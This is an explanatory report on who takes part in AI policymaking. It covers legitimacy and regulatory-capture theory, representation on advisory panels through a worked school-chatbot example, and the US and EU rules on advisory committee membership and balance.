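# Who Takes Part in AI Policymaking: Representation, Public Legitimacy and Industry Capture

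## How governments take outside advice on AI, and what legitimacy and capture mean

When governments make policy on artificial intelligence (AI), their ministries, legislatures and regulatory agencies usually ask companies, academics, trade unions, professional associations and campaigning groups for information and opinions. They do this partly because the law often requires it and partly because officials tend to know less about the technology than the people who build it or work with it. These outsiders are usually called stakeholders, meaning people or groups with an interest in a policy because it will affect them or because they will have to comply with it. A nurse whose hospital uses an algorithm to set shifts is a stakeholder in AI policy, and so is the company that sold the algorithm.

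Critics often complain that AI companies have too much say in writing the rules they will have to follow, and that workers, teachers and health staff have too little. They sometimes mean that the process lacks legitimacy and sometimes that industry has captured it, and either claim can be true without the other.

### The routes by which outsiders reach AI policy

An advisory body is a council, board or task force, made up wholly or partly of outsiders, that recommends policy but does not decide it. The government decides who joins. When the United States Congress provided for a National AI Advisory Committee in 2020, for instance, it left the choice of members to the Secretary of Commerce. *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making* (Beyers and Arras, 2020) classes such committees as closed consultation because policymakers decide who takes part. A law may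 list the kinds of member a committee must have, but officials usually keep some discretion over the names. They can use that discretion to bring in groups that would not have come forward unasked, and so avoid depending on one kind of adviser, or to invite the firms they already know.

A convening is a one-off meeting, forum or summit, such as the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Here too, the host chooses whom to invite. A convening is usually less directly tied to decisions than an advisory body is, since it tends to end in a non-binding declaration, but it may well influence which problems officials treat as urgent. Legislative hearings are similar in that a committee chooses the witnesses. The United States Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, which *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses, included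 one session on election deepfakes and another on the perspectives of industry insiders.

In an open consultation, the government publishes a question or a draft, and anyone may reply. In the United States, an agency that proposes a rule is legally required to invite written comments and consider them before it issues the final version, but it need not follow them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 854 federal rules in which roughly two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies also issue requests for information before proposing anything, and comments at that stage are even further from a decision.

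When anyone can comment, participation is still uneven because nobody has the job of recruiting the groups that stay away. Tran and colleagues gathered 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related calls from ten federal agencies. They excluded 10,452 as too short to hold much substance, and individuals had written about four-fifths of those. After further exclusions, 2,664 comments remained. Businesses wrote 709 of them, more than any other group.

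Outsiders have their most direct role in codes of practice and technical standards, which they help to write, whereas members of an advisory council can only make recommendations to a minister. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a company that provides a general-purpose AI model can rely on an approved code of practice to show that it meets its legal duties. The European Commission picked the independent experts who drafted the first such code, and stakeholders who had applied to take part commented on successive drafts. Committees at standards organisations write the technical standards that engineers work from. Their members are mostly experts nominated by national standards bodies and paid by their own employers. If the Commission recognises a finished standard, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers.

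### Legitimacy

Political scientists usually divide the legitimacy of a policy process into parts. The German scholar Fritz Scharpf introduced two of them in 1970. Input legitimacy depends on participation by the people, meaning whether citizens can make demands and whether government responds. Output legitimacy depends on results for the people, meaning whether the policy solves the problem. In 2013 the political scientist Vivien Schmidt added a third part, throughput, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*. Throughput legitimacy covers what happens between input and output. It depends on how well the process works, how accountable and transparent it is, and how open it is to the groups that want to be consulted.

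For an AI advisory council, input legitimacy depends on who can make themselves heard, including through the politicians they elect. Throughput depends partly on whether the council publishes its minutes, whether members disclose their financial interests, and whether unions get the same access as firms. Output depends on whether the resulting rule does any good and, as Schmidt stresses, whether it fits the values of the people who live under it.

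Schmidt treats the membership of an advisory body as a matter of throughput rather than input. For her, throughput includes the balance of access between business, unions and public-interest organisations inside a consultation, while input from interest groups means pressure on elected representatives through protests, letter-writing and campaigns. Beyers and Arras count the chance to participate as input and the diversity of those consulted as throughput.

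Schmidt holds that throughput behaves differently from the other two kinds of legitimacy. More participation can make up for mediocre policy, and good policy can make up for limited participation. A well-run process earns little public credit and cannot make up for a bad policy, but a corrupt, biased or incompetent one can discredit both the participation and the policy. Her examples include the European Commission led by Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over nepotism and improper contracts (one commissioner had given her personal dentist a contract for research on HIV). The scandal overshadowed the Commission's work on the euro and on enlargement. If Schmidt is right, a balanced AI council will earn a government little credit, while a visibly unbalanced one could discredit even a sound recommendation. However, she argues from theory and well-known scandals, and because scandals are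 cases that have already drawn attention, they cannot show how often people don't mind a biased process.

All three parts can be read as moral standards or as descriptions of what people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the descriptive reading to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe it is. The philosopher John Rawls and others defended the moral reading, on which legitimacy depends on whether the use of political power is actually justified. Some theorists doubt that the two readings are so distinct. David Beetham held that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which requires more than people believing it is legitimate.

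The distinction matters for the study of AI policy mostly because a survey can measure whether people regard a task force as fair, but not whether it was fair. If a government hid the members' shareholdings, people might still rate the task force as fair. Researchers also measure two kinds of belief separately. Beyers and Arras distinguish acceptance of the procedure, which is close to what this report calls procedural legitimacy (how far people see the way a decision was made as fair and democratic), from decision acceptance, people's willingness to accept the decision itself. Someone may think that a committee heard everyone properly and still reject its recommendation.

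### Regulatory capture

The modern theory of capture starts with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the economist George Stigler argued that as a rule regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily ...". He was disputing the view that governments regulate to protect the public. The state can do things for a firm that the firm cannot do for itself, such as pay subsidies, keep new competitors out, hold back substitute products and fix prices. One of Stigler's cases is the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed trucks to carry 14,000 pounds if they served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with trains.

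Stigler did not think that industries always win, but he treated burdensome regulation, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, as exceptional. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous. A retrospective in ProMarket calls the famous sentence in Stigler's article an overclaim and counts it as the first of the article's five core weaknesses.

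A deeper problem is that Stigler inferred a regulation's purpose from its effects. Nearly every policy benefits somebody, so an investigator who looks for winners will find some. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture more strictly, as a persistent shift in the rules, or in how officials apply them, away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A benefit to industry is therefore not enough to show capture. Anyone alleging it must also say what the public interest was, and show that the rules or their application departed from it and that the industry intended the departure and acted to cause it. Carpenter and Moss focus on industry because of its special position, but accept that a labour union or an activist group could also capture a regulation.

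Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a regulation less valuable, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. Stigler mostly associated capture with more regulation, but firms can also get rules weakened or feebly enforced, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. In AI policy, a large developer might favour a licensing scheme that small rivals cannot afford, or might work to prevent any scheme.

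AI regulation may be vulnerable to capture. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that a few large technology companies stand to gain a great deal from badly designed rules whose costs are spread thinly across everyone else, and that agencies short of expertise turn to the industry for guidance. This dependence can lead to information capture, in which industry gets its way by controlling the amount or content of the information regulators rely on. Dickinson concludes that legislatures should mostly leave new technologies to existing general law. Carpenter and Moss, however, argue that writers on capture move too quickly from suspecting that industry has bent a rule to concluding that the rule should be removed. They think much capture is probably weak, and that removing the rule may be exactly what an industry seeking weaker regulation wants.

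Under the stricter definition, industry participation alone is not capture. If an AI company tells an advisory body that a proposed safety test cannot be run on the systems it is meant for, and the body rewrites the test so that it can, the company has influenced policy and perhaps saved itself money, but the public has a better test. If the company had instead persuaded the body to adopt a test that every product would pass, that would look more like capture, even though the body's membership would be the same. A company can also influence an agency without holding a seat, for instance by threatening to sue. A membership list is therefore evidence only that companies had an opportunity to influence policy, though that is a reason to investigate further.

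The public mostly sees the list, or a news story about it, so perceived capture, the belief that industry controls a policy process, can differ from actual capture. Carpenter and Moss think false alarms are more common than missed cases. They describe a telecommunications regulator that made a series of industry-friendly decisions, after which a commissioner with a pivotal vote left to become a vice president at a regulated company. They say capture is plausible in that case but far from proven.

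Capture can also go unnoticed. Carpenter and Moss discuss cultural capture, in which officials who deal constantly with an industry come to share its assumptions and cannot easily imagine another approach. The officials may be unaware of it, and outsiders have little evidence of it. Under their stricter definition, a shared outlook counts as capture only if firms deliberately cultivated it for their own benefit and to the public's detriment. Carpenter and Moss concede that requiring proof of intent may leave some real capture undiagnosed.

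A letter from 1892 illustrates both errors. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the new federal railway regulator. He wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would lean further toward the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof that the commission was captured. Carpenter and Moss observe that it proves only that one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted capture. Yet Olney described a form of capture that the public does not perceive, in which the regulator's existence reassures people while the industry carries on as before.

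### Who counts as a representative

Disputes about who sits on a body are often about whether a group "has a representative" there, a phrase that covers two different relationships. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes both, drawing on the work of the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. In descriptive representation, the representative shares the background, experience or interests of the people represented. The other relationship is formal and has two elements, authorisation and accountability. Authorisation is the process by which someone gains the standing to act for others, and accountability is the means by which those others can demand an explanation or remove the person.

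A teacher whom a minister picks for an AI task force resembles other teachers and may know exactly how chatbots affect homework, but teachers did not choose her and cannot remove her. An official sent by a teachers' union has the union's authority and answers to it, even if he has not taught for twenty years. Neither is certain to advance what teachers need, which Pitkin treats separately as substantive representation. Cause groups, which speak for a broad social interest such as consumers or the environment, fit neither pattern well. Consumers as a whole have not elected the organisation that speaks for them, and its staff need not be typical consumers.

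Jane Mansbridge (1999) argued in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* that representatives who resemble the people they represent improve deliberation where a group mistrusts those in power and where its interests are "uncrystallized", meaning not yet worked out into settled positions. A representative who has lived the group's experience can then respond to questions that no mandate foresaw. Such a representative can also strengthen the group's attachment to the political system if the group has a history of subordination. Mansbridge was writing about legislatures, but her point about uncrystallized interests carries over fairly naturally to occupations that are only beginning to learn how AI will affect them.

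Mansbridge (2015), in *Should Workers Represent Workers?*, also warns that attention to background can distract citizens from whether a representative is able and wants to promote good policy, and she holds that this risk is more worth taking in some historical contexts than in others. Accountability does not always require the power to dismiss. In *Contingent Yes Revisited* she suggests that where representatives and the people they represent largely share interests, an obligation to explain oneself usually works better than monitoring and sanctions. By that standard, the teacher the minister appointed could be answerable to other teachers if she had to report back to them and take their questions, though a minister's appointment letter does not usually require this.

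## Competing grounds for a place in the process

Suppose an education ministry must fill a 12-member panel to advise it on chatbots in schools. Pupils, parents, teachers, head teachers, AI companies, researchers, privacy campaigners and local politicians all want seats, and all can give a respectable reason, but the reasons are of different kinds. A pupil might claim a seat because the policy will shape her education, an engineer because he knows how chatbots work, and a councillor because people voted for her. These claims can't be compared on a common scale, so a ministry that calls its panel balanced has already decided, often without saying so, which kinds of reason count.

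### Being affected by the decision

Perhaps the most intuitive claim is that people should have a say in decisions that change their lives, which political theorists call the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian, a compilation of Roman law, that what touches all similarly must be approved by all. One argument for the principle is that it protects people's interests, which decision-makers easily overlook when those people cannot influence them. Another is that autonomy includes having some control over the forces that shape one's life.

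The philosopher Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, showed that the principle is hard to apply before a decision has been made. Whom a decision affects depends on what the decision is, and that depends on who makes it. The school panel would face this problem. If it recommends letting chatbots mark homework, teaching assistants may lose working hours. If it recommends a ban, dyslexic pupils who use chatbots to help them read lose that support. The ministry cannot know which of these groups to seat until the panel has reported, and the report will depend partly on whom the ministry seated.

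Goodin's remedy was to count everyone whom any possible outcome would affect, compared with the status quo. However, choosing which options are up for decision also affects people. Since almost anything could go on the agenda, Goodin concluded that the principle would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". He accepted that this is impossible and suggested that international law might instead compensate outsiders for what a decision does to them.

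Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, replies that the problem comes from trying to fix the membership permanently. He imagines two neighbouring towns, A and B. B's residents have no claim to influence A's decisions while those decisions don't affect them, but they should gain one if A starts to build power plants that send toxins into B. Fung also restricts the principle to organisations whose decisions "regularly or deeply" affect a person's important interests. On this reading, the ministry could start with pupils and teachers, and add teaching assistants if the panel took up marking. The reply works better for a town than for a panel that meets for six months and dissolves, because the panel may finish before anyone notices whom it left out.

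The philosopher Robert Nozick raises a different objection. A woman's choice of husband affects every man who has proposed to her, yet nobody thinks the rejected suitors should get a vote. Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, answers that only essential interests count, namely those in developing one's abilities and governing one's own life, and that a person's claim grows with how much a decision affects those interests. On this view, the suitors' preferences cannot override the woman's interest in running her own life.

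Warren's test gives great weight to a pupil's education and little to a chatbot company's sales, though it might give some to the livelihoods of the company's employees. Some theorists would exclude the company more simply, because they think only people who stand to lose from a decision have a claim. *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry* rejects this simpler approach and argues that whether only those people have a claim depends on the reasons for holding the principle.

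### Knowledge, and the case for industry members

Knowing more than the officials gives people an obvious claim to sit on an advisory body, whether or not their own interests are at stake. A researcher who has run classroom trials of chatbots has a strong claim on this ground even if she has no children and owns no shares, while a worried parent may have none.

Expertise is also the main argument for including industry members. A company's engineers know what data a product stores, how often its filters miss a harmful reply, and how long a change would take. Much of this is unpublished, so independent experts cannot supply it. Engineers can also tell a panel what is feasible. Suppose a panel with no industry member recommends that schools use only chatbots that never give a pupil a wrong answer. No developer could guarantee that, so schools would have to give up chatbots or, more likely,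 ignore the rule. Or suppose the panel recommends that vendors check every pupil's age. Vendors might then have to collect identity documents, which privacy rules are meant to prevent. A company member could raise such problems at the first meeting, when they are easy to fix. Products also change within months, and a panel that works from last year's versions may write rules for features that no longer exist.

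The people with the knowledge may also profit from how the panel uses it. If a company says that a safeguard is infeasible, the other members may be unable to check, and information capture begins with that dependence. Much of what the panel must settle is also not technical. In *on government versus governance, or the rule of law versus pragmatism*, a commentary on the political scientist Theodore Lowi, Levine writes that science has no answer to a question like "what is safe?" and that there are usually scientists on both sides. An engineer can estimate how often a chatbot gives children bad medical advice, but everybody should have a say in what rate is acceptable.

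Defenders of industry membership reply that companies left off the panel would still have an interest in the policy, and the ministry would still need information from them. Officials would consult them privately, and nobody else would hear the answers. On a panel, rival firms and independent researchers can challenge a company's claims. This argument seems right where the other members know enough to do so, and much weaker otherwise.

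Companies without a seat can have influence even if they never lobby or threaten to sue. Fung draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that politicians must keep businesses willing to invest and hire, and so tend to anticipate what businesses want. Critics of industry membership can argue that companies already have a lot of power and should not be given a seat as well. Defenders can answer that a seat at least makes some of that influence visible.

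### Carrying the policy out

One argument is that people who will have to carry out a policy should help design it, because they can see where it will break down and can quietly let it fail. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that teachers, police officers and other front-line staff in effect make policy through the discretion they exercise every day. A rule against unsupervised chatbot use, for example, is in practice whatever teachers enforce in class. The case for including them also applies to head teachers who must find the money and companies that must alter their products.

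But people who carry out a policy may prefer an easy one to a good one. Teachers might resist logging every harmful chatbot reply, even if the logs would protect pupils, and few people would let the police alone write the rules on searches. Policymakers could give these groups a large say over timing, training and cost and a smaller one over the policy's aim, but in practice these questions overlap. If teachers report that the logs would take five hours a week, that workload is also a reason to reconsider the aim.

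### Offsetting a stronger party

In 1952 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith popularised the term "countervailing power" for the ability of strong buyers, unions and other organised groups to check powerful firms. Applied to advisory bodies, the idea is that seats should make up for inequalities elsewhere. If AI companies already have lobbyists and regular meetings with ministers, a panel with equal numbers from each side leaves the whole process unequal. On this view, the weaker side deserves extra seats even if it is not especially wise or numerous. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, part of a series produced with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is linked to the main American union federation, argues that workers need countervailing power as employers deploy AI. It is about bargaining with employers, but the reasoning extends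 easily to public bodies.

A seat does not make a weak group strong, since a union official with no technical staff may sit opposite a company member with fifty. New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (2026) therefore ties standing to organising and funding worker and community groups so that they can engage where the key decisions are made. The groups meant to offset industry's influence may also speak for few people. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, observes that American workers face AI when union membership is at a historic low. A union also has its own interests, which can diverge from those of pupils as much as a company's can.

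Supporters can answer that a counterweight, whoever it represents, is useful if it has the means and motive to challenge the stronger party's claims. That justifies putting opponents on the panel, but it is no reason to think a deal between them would serve the public.

### An elected mandate, and the case against stakeholder bodies

Only elected politicians can claim that the whole electorate had an equal vote in choosing them and can remove them. On this ground, a panel of stakeholders can at most assist the legislature, and may become a rival to it.

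Lowi made the best-known case that representation through interest groups had become a rival to popular control. In *The End of Liberalism*, first published in 1969, he argued that the American state grew by taking on programmes that organised interests demanded and assigning the programmes to administrative agencies, which those interests then captured. He called this system interest-group liberalism. Congress would pass a vague law, such as an instruction to the Federal Power Commission to set "just and reasonable" rates, and the agency and the groups that dealt with it would later make the real choices through bargaining. *Juridical Democracy versus American Democracy* quotes his phrase for the result, "the atrophy of institutions of popular control".

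Lowi was attacking the theory of pluralism as well as a practice. Pluralists held that every interest has a group to speak for it or will soon form one, that a group's leaders say what its members would say, and that no public interest stands above the bargain the groups reach. According to Levine, Lowi objected that some groups are much easier to organise than others, and that organisations represent some of their members better than others. He also objected that citizens cannot follow dozens of negotiations at once, so they can't tell whom to blame for a policy. For example, the school panel could agree on a package in which companies get contracts, the teachers' union gets money for training and researchers get access to data. That would satisfy every group on the panel but leave pupils and taxpayers worse off. Lowi wanted legislatures to write clear statutes, and courts to strike down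 laws that leave the basic decisions to agencies.

The legal scholar Michael Dorf and the social theorist Charles Sabel, whom Levine sets against Lowi, think this is unworkable because national affairs are "too complex, diverse, and volatile" for brief general laws. They would let local bodies try different policies, provided those bodies share their results and keep to democratic principles. Chatbots in schools look like a good case for their approach, since a detailed statute could be out of date before schools put it into effect.

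The electoral ground also has a weakness here, because most pupils are too young to vote, and adults choose a government on so many issues at once that few will ever base their vote on school chatbots. Lowi's critique also applies less to a body that only recommends, because he objected above all to bargains that gain the force of law. But much of his critique still applies if ministers adopt a panel's whole package because the groups have agreed on it, since any legislator who amends it can then be accused of breaking the deal.

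### Filling the 12 seats

The table shows how each ground, applied alone, would divide the seats on the school panel. The numbers are rough judgements, and another official could reasonably move a seat or two.

| Group | Affected | Knowledge | Carrying out | Offsetting power | Elected mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Parents | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Teachers | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
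| Head teachers and IT staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| AI companies | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Independent researchers | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Privacy and child-welfare groups | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Elected politicians | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The choice of ground matters most for pupils, who are the largest group if seats go to those affected by the policy but have no place if the ministry wants only people who will carry it out. Independent researchers get four seats for their knowledge and none on any other ground. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that the principle excludes people as well as including them, and that if rights to take part depend on interests, it is not obvious that those rights should be equal. The privacy and child-welfare organisations are cause groups, and they get seats only as a counterweight to the companies. A ministry that wants only expertise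 from its panel will therefore tend to leave them out, even if it has no hostility towards them.

On each of the four grounds other than an elected mandate, teachers get at least three seats, because they are affected, know classrooms, would have to apply the rules and have unions. AI companies get one to three seats on each of the four. A panel with seven company members would be hard to defend on any of the five grounds, and a panel with no teachers would be hard to defend unless elected politicians filled every seat.

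The different grounds all support giving teachers a seat, but each favors a different representative. Someone chosen for knowledge should have taught with chatbots, while someone chosen to offset the companies' influence should probably be a union official with staff and the authority to bargain. If teachers are included because the policy affects them, an ordinary teacher would do, and the ministry could even choose one by lottery. Company seats raise the same issue, because an engineer can explain how the product fails but the firm may prefer to send a lobbyist.

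### A hearing, a vote and a veto

Much of the conflict between the grounds comes from treating a place on the panel as a single thing. A place may give a group a hearing, which obliges the panel to consider its views, a vote on the panel's recommendation, or a veto over it. Goodin wrote about votes, and Warren argues that the all-affected principle no longer has absurd results once people can have other kinds of influence. Fung and Gray list several, including the right to speak at a council meeting and a duty on decision-makers to review how their choices affect people.

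Bauböck makes a similar division for states in *Drei demokratische Inklusionsprinzipien* ("Three principles of democratic inclusion"). In his view, a democracy must take into account the interests that its decisions harm, give everyone subject to its laws equal rights and ways to contest those laws, and offer citizenship to people with genuine ties to it.

Knowledge is mostly a reason to give someone a hearing. An engineer can explain why a safeguard will not work without having a vote, although the panel may need to call her back when its draft changes. People whom the policy deeply affects have a better claim to a vote. So does a group that is there to offset a stronger one, because if it only has a hearing, the stronger side can listen and then vote against it. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* favours industry standard boards for workplace AI, on which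 worker representatives usually help to set the rules for a whole sector. The electoral ground gives ministers and legislators the final veto over the panel's recommendations.

A panel's voting rule can give members vetoes that nobody intended. If the school panel decides by simple majority, a recommendation needs seven of the 12 votes, and three company members who want to stop it must find three allies. If it needs a two-thirds majority, or eight votes, they must find only two. If the ministry asks for unanimity so that the report carries more weight, a single company member or teacher can block a recommendation.

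## The rules on who may be appointed

A US federal agency that wanted a panel like the one on school chatbots would have to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The Act's balance requirement obliges the agency to appoint members with a fair spread of viewpoints. The European Union has a similar requirement for one of the bodies that advise on its AI Act. Neither law sets the number of seats for any group, so a lot depends on whether anyone can challenge the official who picks the members.

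### What the US Act requires

The Act's current text, *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022) in the U.S. Code, covers committees, boards, councils, task forces and similar groups, whatever the agency calls them. A statute, the President or an agency must have "established or utilized" the group to get advice for the President or for federal agencies or officers. The Act excludes groups made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees.

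Before creating a committee on its own authority, an agency must find, on the record, that the committee is in the public interest, and announce it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The committee cannot meet until the agency has filed a charter stating the committee's purpose, duties, expected cost and likely number of meetings. Meetings are open to the public, and interested people may speak or send in statements, within reasonable limits. The agency must keep detailed minutes and let the public inspect drafts and working papers, except material that freedom-of-information law protects. Officials can close part of a meeting but must give written reasons. A federal employee must attend every meeting and can adjourn it. Committees generally expire after two years unless the government renews them or a statute sets a different term.

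The passage on balance sets its requirement indirectly, through guidelines for Congress. Any law creating a committee should require a membership "fairly balanced" in its points of view and in the functions the committee will perform. The President and agency heads are to follow the same guidelines when they create committees themselves, "to the extent they are applicable". The guidelines also call for safeguards to prevent the appointing official or any special interest from improperly influencing the advice.

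The Act does not define "fairly balanced", and a committee can have one of the two kinds of balance without the other. If its function is to check the statistics behind a safety test, it might need only statisticians, who may all have similar views about AI companies.

### Experts and representatives

Agencies usually appoint outsiders as either "special government employees" or representatives. Special government employees are chosen for their own expertise and become temporary federal employees, normally serving no more than 130 days a year. Representatives are chosen to speak for an outside group, such as an industry or a union, and do not become government employees.

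The legal reference chapter *Federal Advisory Committee Act* notes that the Act sets no conflict-of-interest rules for members. Those rules come mainly from federal criminal law, which applies to special government employees and mostly does not apply to representatives. A special government employee must report her finances to the agency and, unless an exemption applies or the agency grants a waiver, stay out of matters that would directly affect them. An AI engineer with a large holding of her employer's shares might have to sit out a discussion of a testing rule that would cost the company money. If the agency had instead appointed her to represent the AI industry, she could join the discussion and argue against the rule.

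Representatives aren't checked for conflicts of interest because everyone knows they are partial, and the agency chose them for that. But the agency also decides whom to label a representative, and the wrong label can hide a conflict. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some agencies had wanted people's expert judgement but appointed them as representatives, so nobody had checked them for conflicts.

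The distinction also weakened an attempt to keep lobbyists off committees. In a 2010 memorandum, President Obama told agencies to stop appointing federally registered lobbyists. After several lobbyists sued, the administration narrowed the ban in 2014 to people serving in an individual capacity, so lobbyists could again sit as representatives. Even the original ban did not stop a company from sending an executive who was not a registered lobbyist. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2016) describes a bill that would have clarified the ethics rules for members and let the public suggest candidates. The House passed it in March 2016, but it stalled in the Senate.

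### Groups outside the Act

When a group falls outside the Act, the Act does not require officials to balance its membership, file a charter, open its meetings or publish its minutes. They may do some of these things anyway, or other laws may require them to.

The exclusion for groups of officials applies even when outsiders strongly influence the group. In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney led a task force on energy policy whose members were all federal officials. The Sierra Club and Judicial Watch sued because they believed that energy executives and lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were members in practice. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against them in 2005, holding that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote on the group's decisions or a veto over them. A White House task force of cabinet secretaries can therefore consult AI companies every week without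 having to consult other groups, such as teachers.

The Act also exempts committees that the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve System establishes or uses, so the Federal Reserve could fill a task force on AI entirely with bank and technology executives. The Director of National Intelligence can exempt a committee of that office by finding that national security prevents it from complying. The Act does not cover groups that advise state or local officials, so only state law governs a governor's AI council. ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a summary by the federal agency that studies administrative procedure, adds that some other statutes exempt particular activities.

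Committees that the National Academy of Sciences creates are also excluded, but Congress put other safeguards in place. An agency may not use such a committee's advice if the agency managed or controlled the committee. The academy must also publish the names and short biographies of the people it appoints and let the public comment on them.

A panel can also fall outside the Act when an agency hires a contractor to convene it. The legal reference chapter describes a 1999 ruling about a panel of technical advisers to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA's contract required a consultant to convene the panel, and the EPA had to approve the members, but the court held that the agency had neither "established" nor "utilized" it.

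Many meetings also fall outside the rules because federal regulations exclude those at which officials seek advice from each person individually rather than from the group as a whole. If officials invite 40 AI executives to a forum and listen to them one after another, they probably have not created a committee, but they might have if they had asked the executives to agree on recommendations.

### Whether anyone can enforce balance

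According to the legal reference chapter, it is unclear whether the Act itself gives anyone a right to sue. Most challengers rely instead on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for court review of agency actions. That law does not allow review of decisions that the law leaves wholly to an agency's discretion, and judges have disagreed about whether choosing a balanced committee is such a decision.

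The best-known ruling against review came from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. A group of public health organisations had asked for a public health member on each of six committees that advise American trade negotiators, including one on information technology and electronic commerce. Members of these committees see confidential trade information and advise on bargaining positions. Smith (2008), in *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade*, wrote for the court that it had "no meaningful standards to apply". The trade statute called for committees that represented industry, labour, agricultural or service interests as far as practicable, but neither it nor the advisory committee law defined which perspectives made a committee balanced. The court therefore had no reasoned way to decide how many public health members a committee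 needed, if any. Smith quoted an earlier opinion by another judge that the relevant points of view are "virtually infinite", which makes the choice among them political.

Smith called the holding narrow and left open whether courts in the Ninth Circuit could review balance under other statutes. Three other appeals courts had already done so. In the Tenth Circuit's case, regulations specified which interests should be represented on councils that advise on public land, so the judges had a standard for reviewing the membership.

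Challengers can still lose when a court agrees to review a committee's balance. In 1983 the appeals court in Washington considered anti-hunger campaigners' complaint about the membership of a committee that President Reagan had set up to find savings in federal programmes. The courts found no unlawful imbalance, because the President had wanted business leaders' advice on managing large organisations. By the same reasoning, a President who asked a committee only how to speed up the use of AI in industry could probably defend appointing mostly executives.

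Challengers have sometimes won in court. Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, describes an earlier case about a 23-member trade committee on chemicals. The government had promised in previous litigation to appoint an environmentalist, but it appointed a fellow of the Mercatus Center, a conservative research centre, who had often opposed environmental regulation. Judge Barbara Rothstein ruled that this fell short of fair balance.

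A more recent case concerns the committee that recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. On 9 June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members and replaced them. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in Boston, where the appeals court had held in 2020 that judges could review a committee's balance. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026) reports that Judge Brian Murphy found the groups likely to win their claim that the new committee was unbalanced. According to AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, Murphy found that only six of 15 members had any meaningful experience of vaccines, although the committee's charter required such expertise. The charter gave him a standard that the Ninth Circuit had lacked. Teachers or nurses who want seats on an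 AI committee would therefore gain much more from a statute or charter that names their profession than from the general duty of balance.

Murphy's order of March 2026 blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving. The government appealed that part, and *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports on the hearing of 6 October. The appeals court's chief judge said the order did not explain why the law allowed Murphy to block the appointees. By the hearing, the committee had cancelled two meetings and had not met since the ruling. The government argued the committee could not reach a quorum, because a court might block any new members too. Even a successful lawsuit can leave a committee idle, and the government still chooses the replacements.

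### The European Commission's expert groups

The European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted general rules for its expert groups in 2016. They divide outside members into three categories. The first is individuals who serve in a personal capacity and must act independently in the public interest. The second is individuals who represent an interest shared by several stakeholders, such as small software firms in general, and who may not represent a single company. The third is organisations, such as companies, universities, trade unions or charities. The organisation holds the seat and chooses its delegate, so it can replace one who stops representing its views. National authorities and other public bodies can also be members.

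The first two categories roughly match the American categories of expert and representative. People who serve in a personal capacity must declare their interests, and the European Commission publishes the declarations. People who speak for a shared interest must instead be on the EU's public register of lobbyists, as must organisations. The Commission's departments should aim for a balance of expertise and interests as far as possible. The Commission generally selects members through public calls for applications, with exceptions for public authorities and certain representative bodies, and it lists every group in a public register.

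### The AI Act's forum and panel

The EU's AI Act largely separates interest representatives from independent experts by creating two advisory bodies. Article 67 sets up an advisory forum of stakeholders, and Article 68 sets up a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission appointed both on 1 June 2026.

*The Advisory Forum* (2026), from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the forum's membership must be balanced between commercial and non-commercial interests and, on the commercial side, between small and larger firms. The article lists industry, start-ups, small firms, civil society and academia. It does not name trade unions, though the Act's preamble counts "social partners", which include both unions and employers' organisations, as part of civil society. Members serve for two years and can serve a second term.

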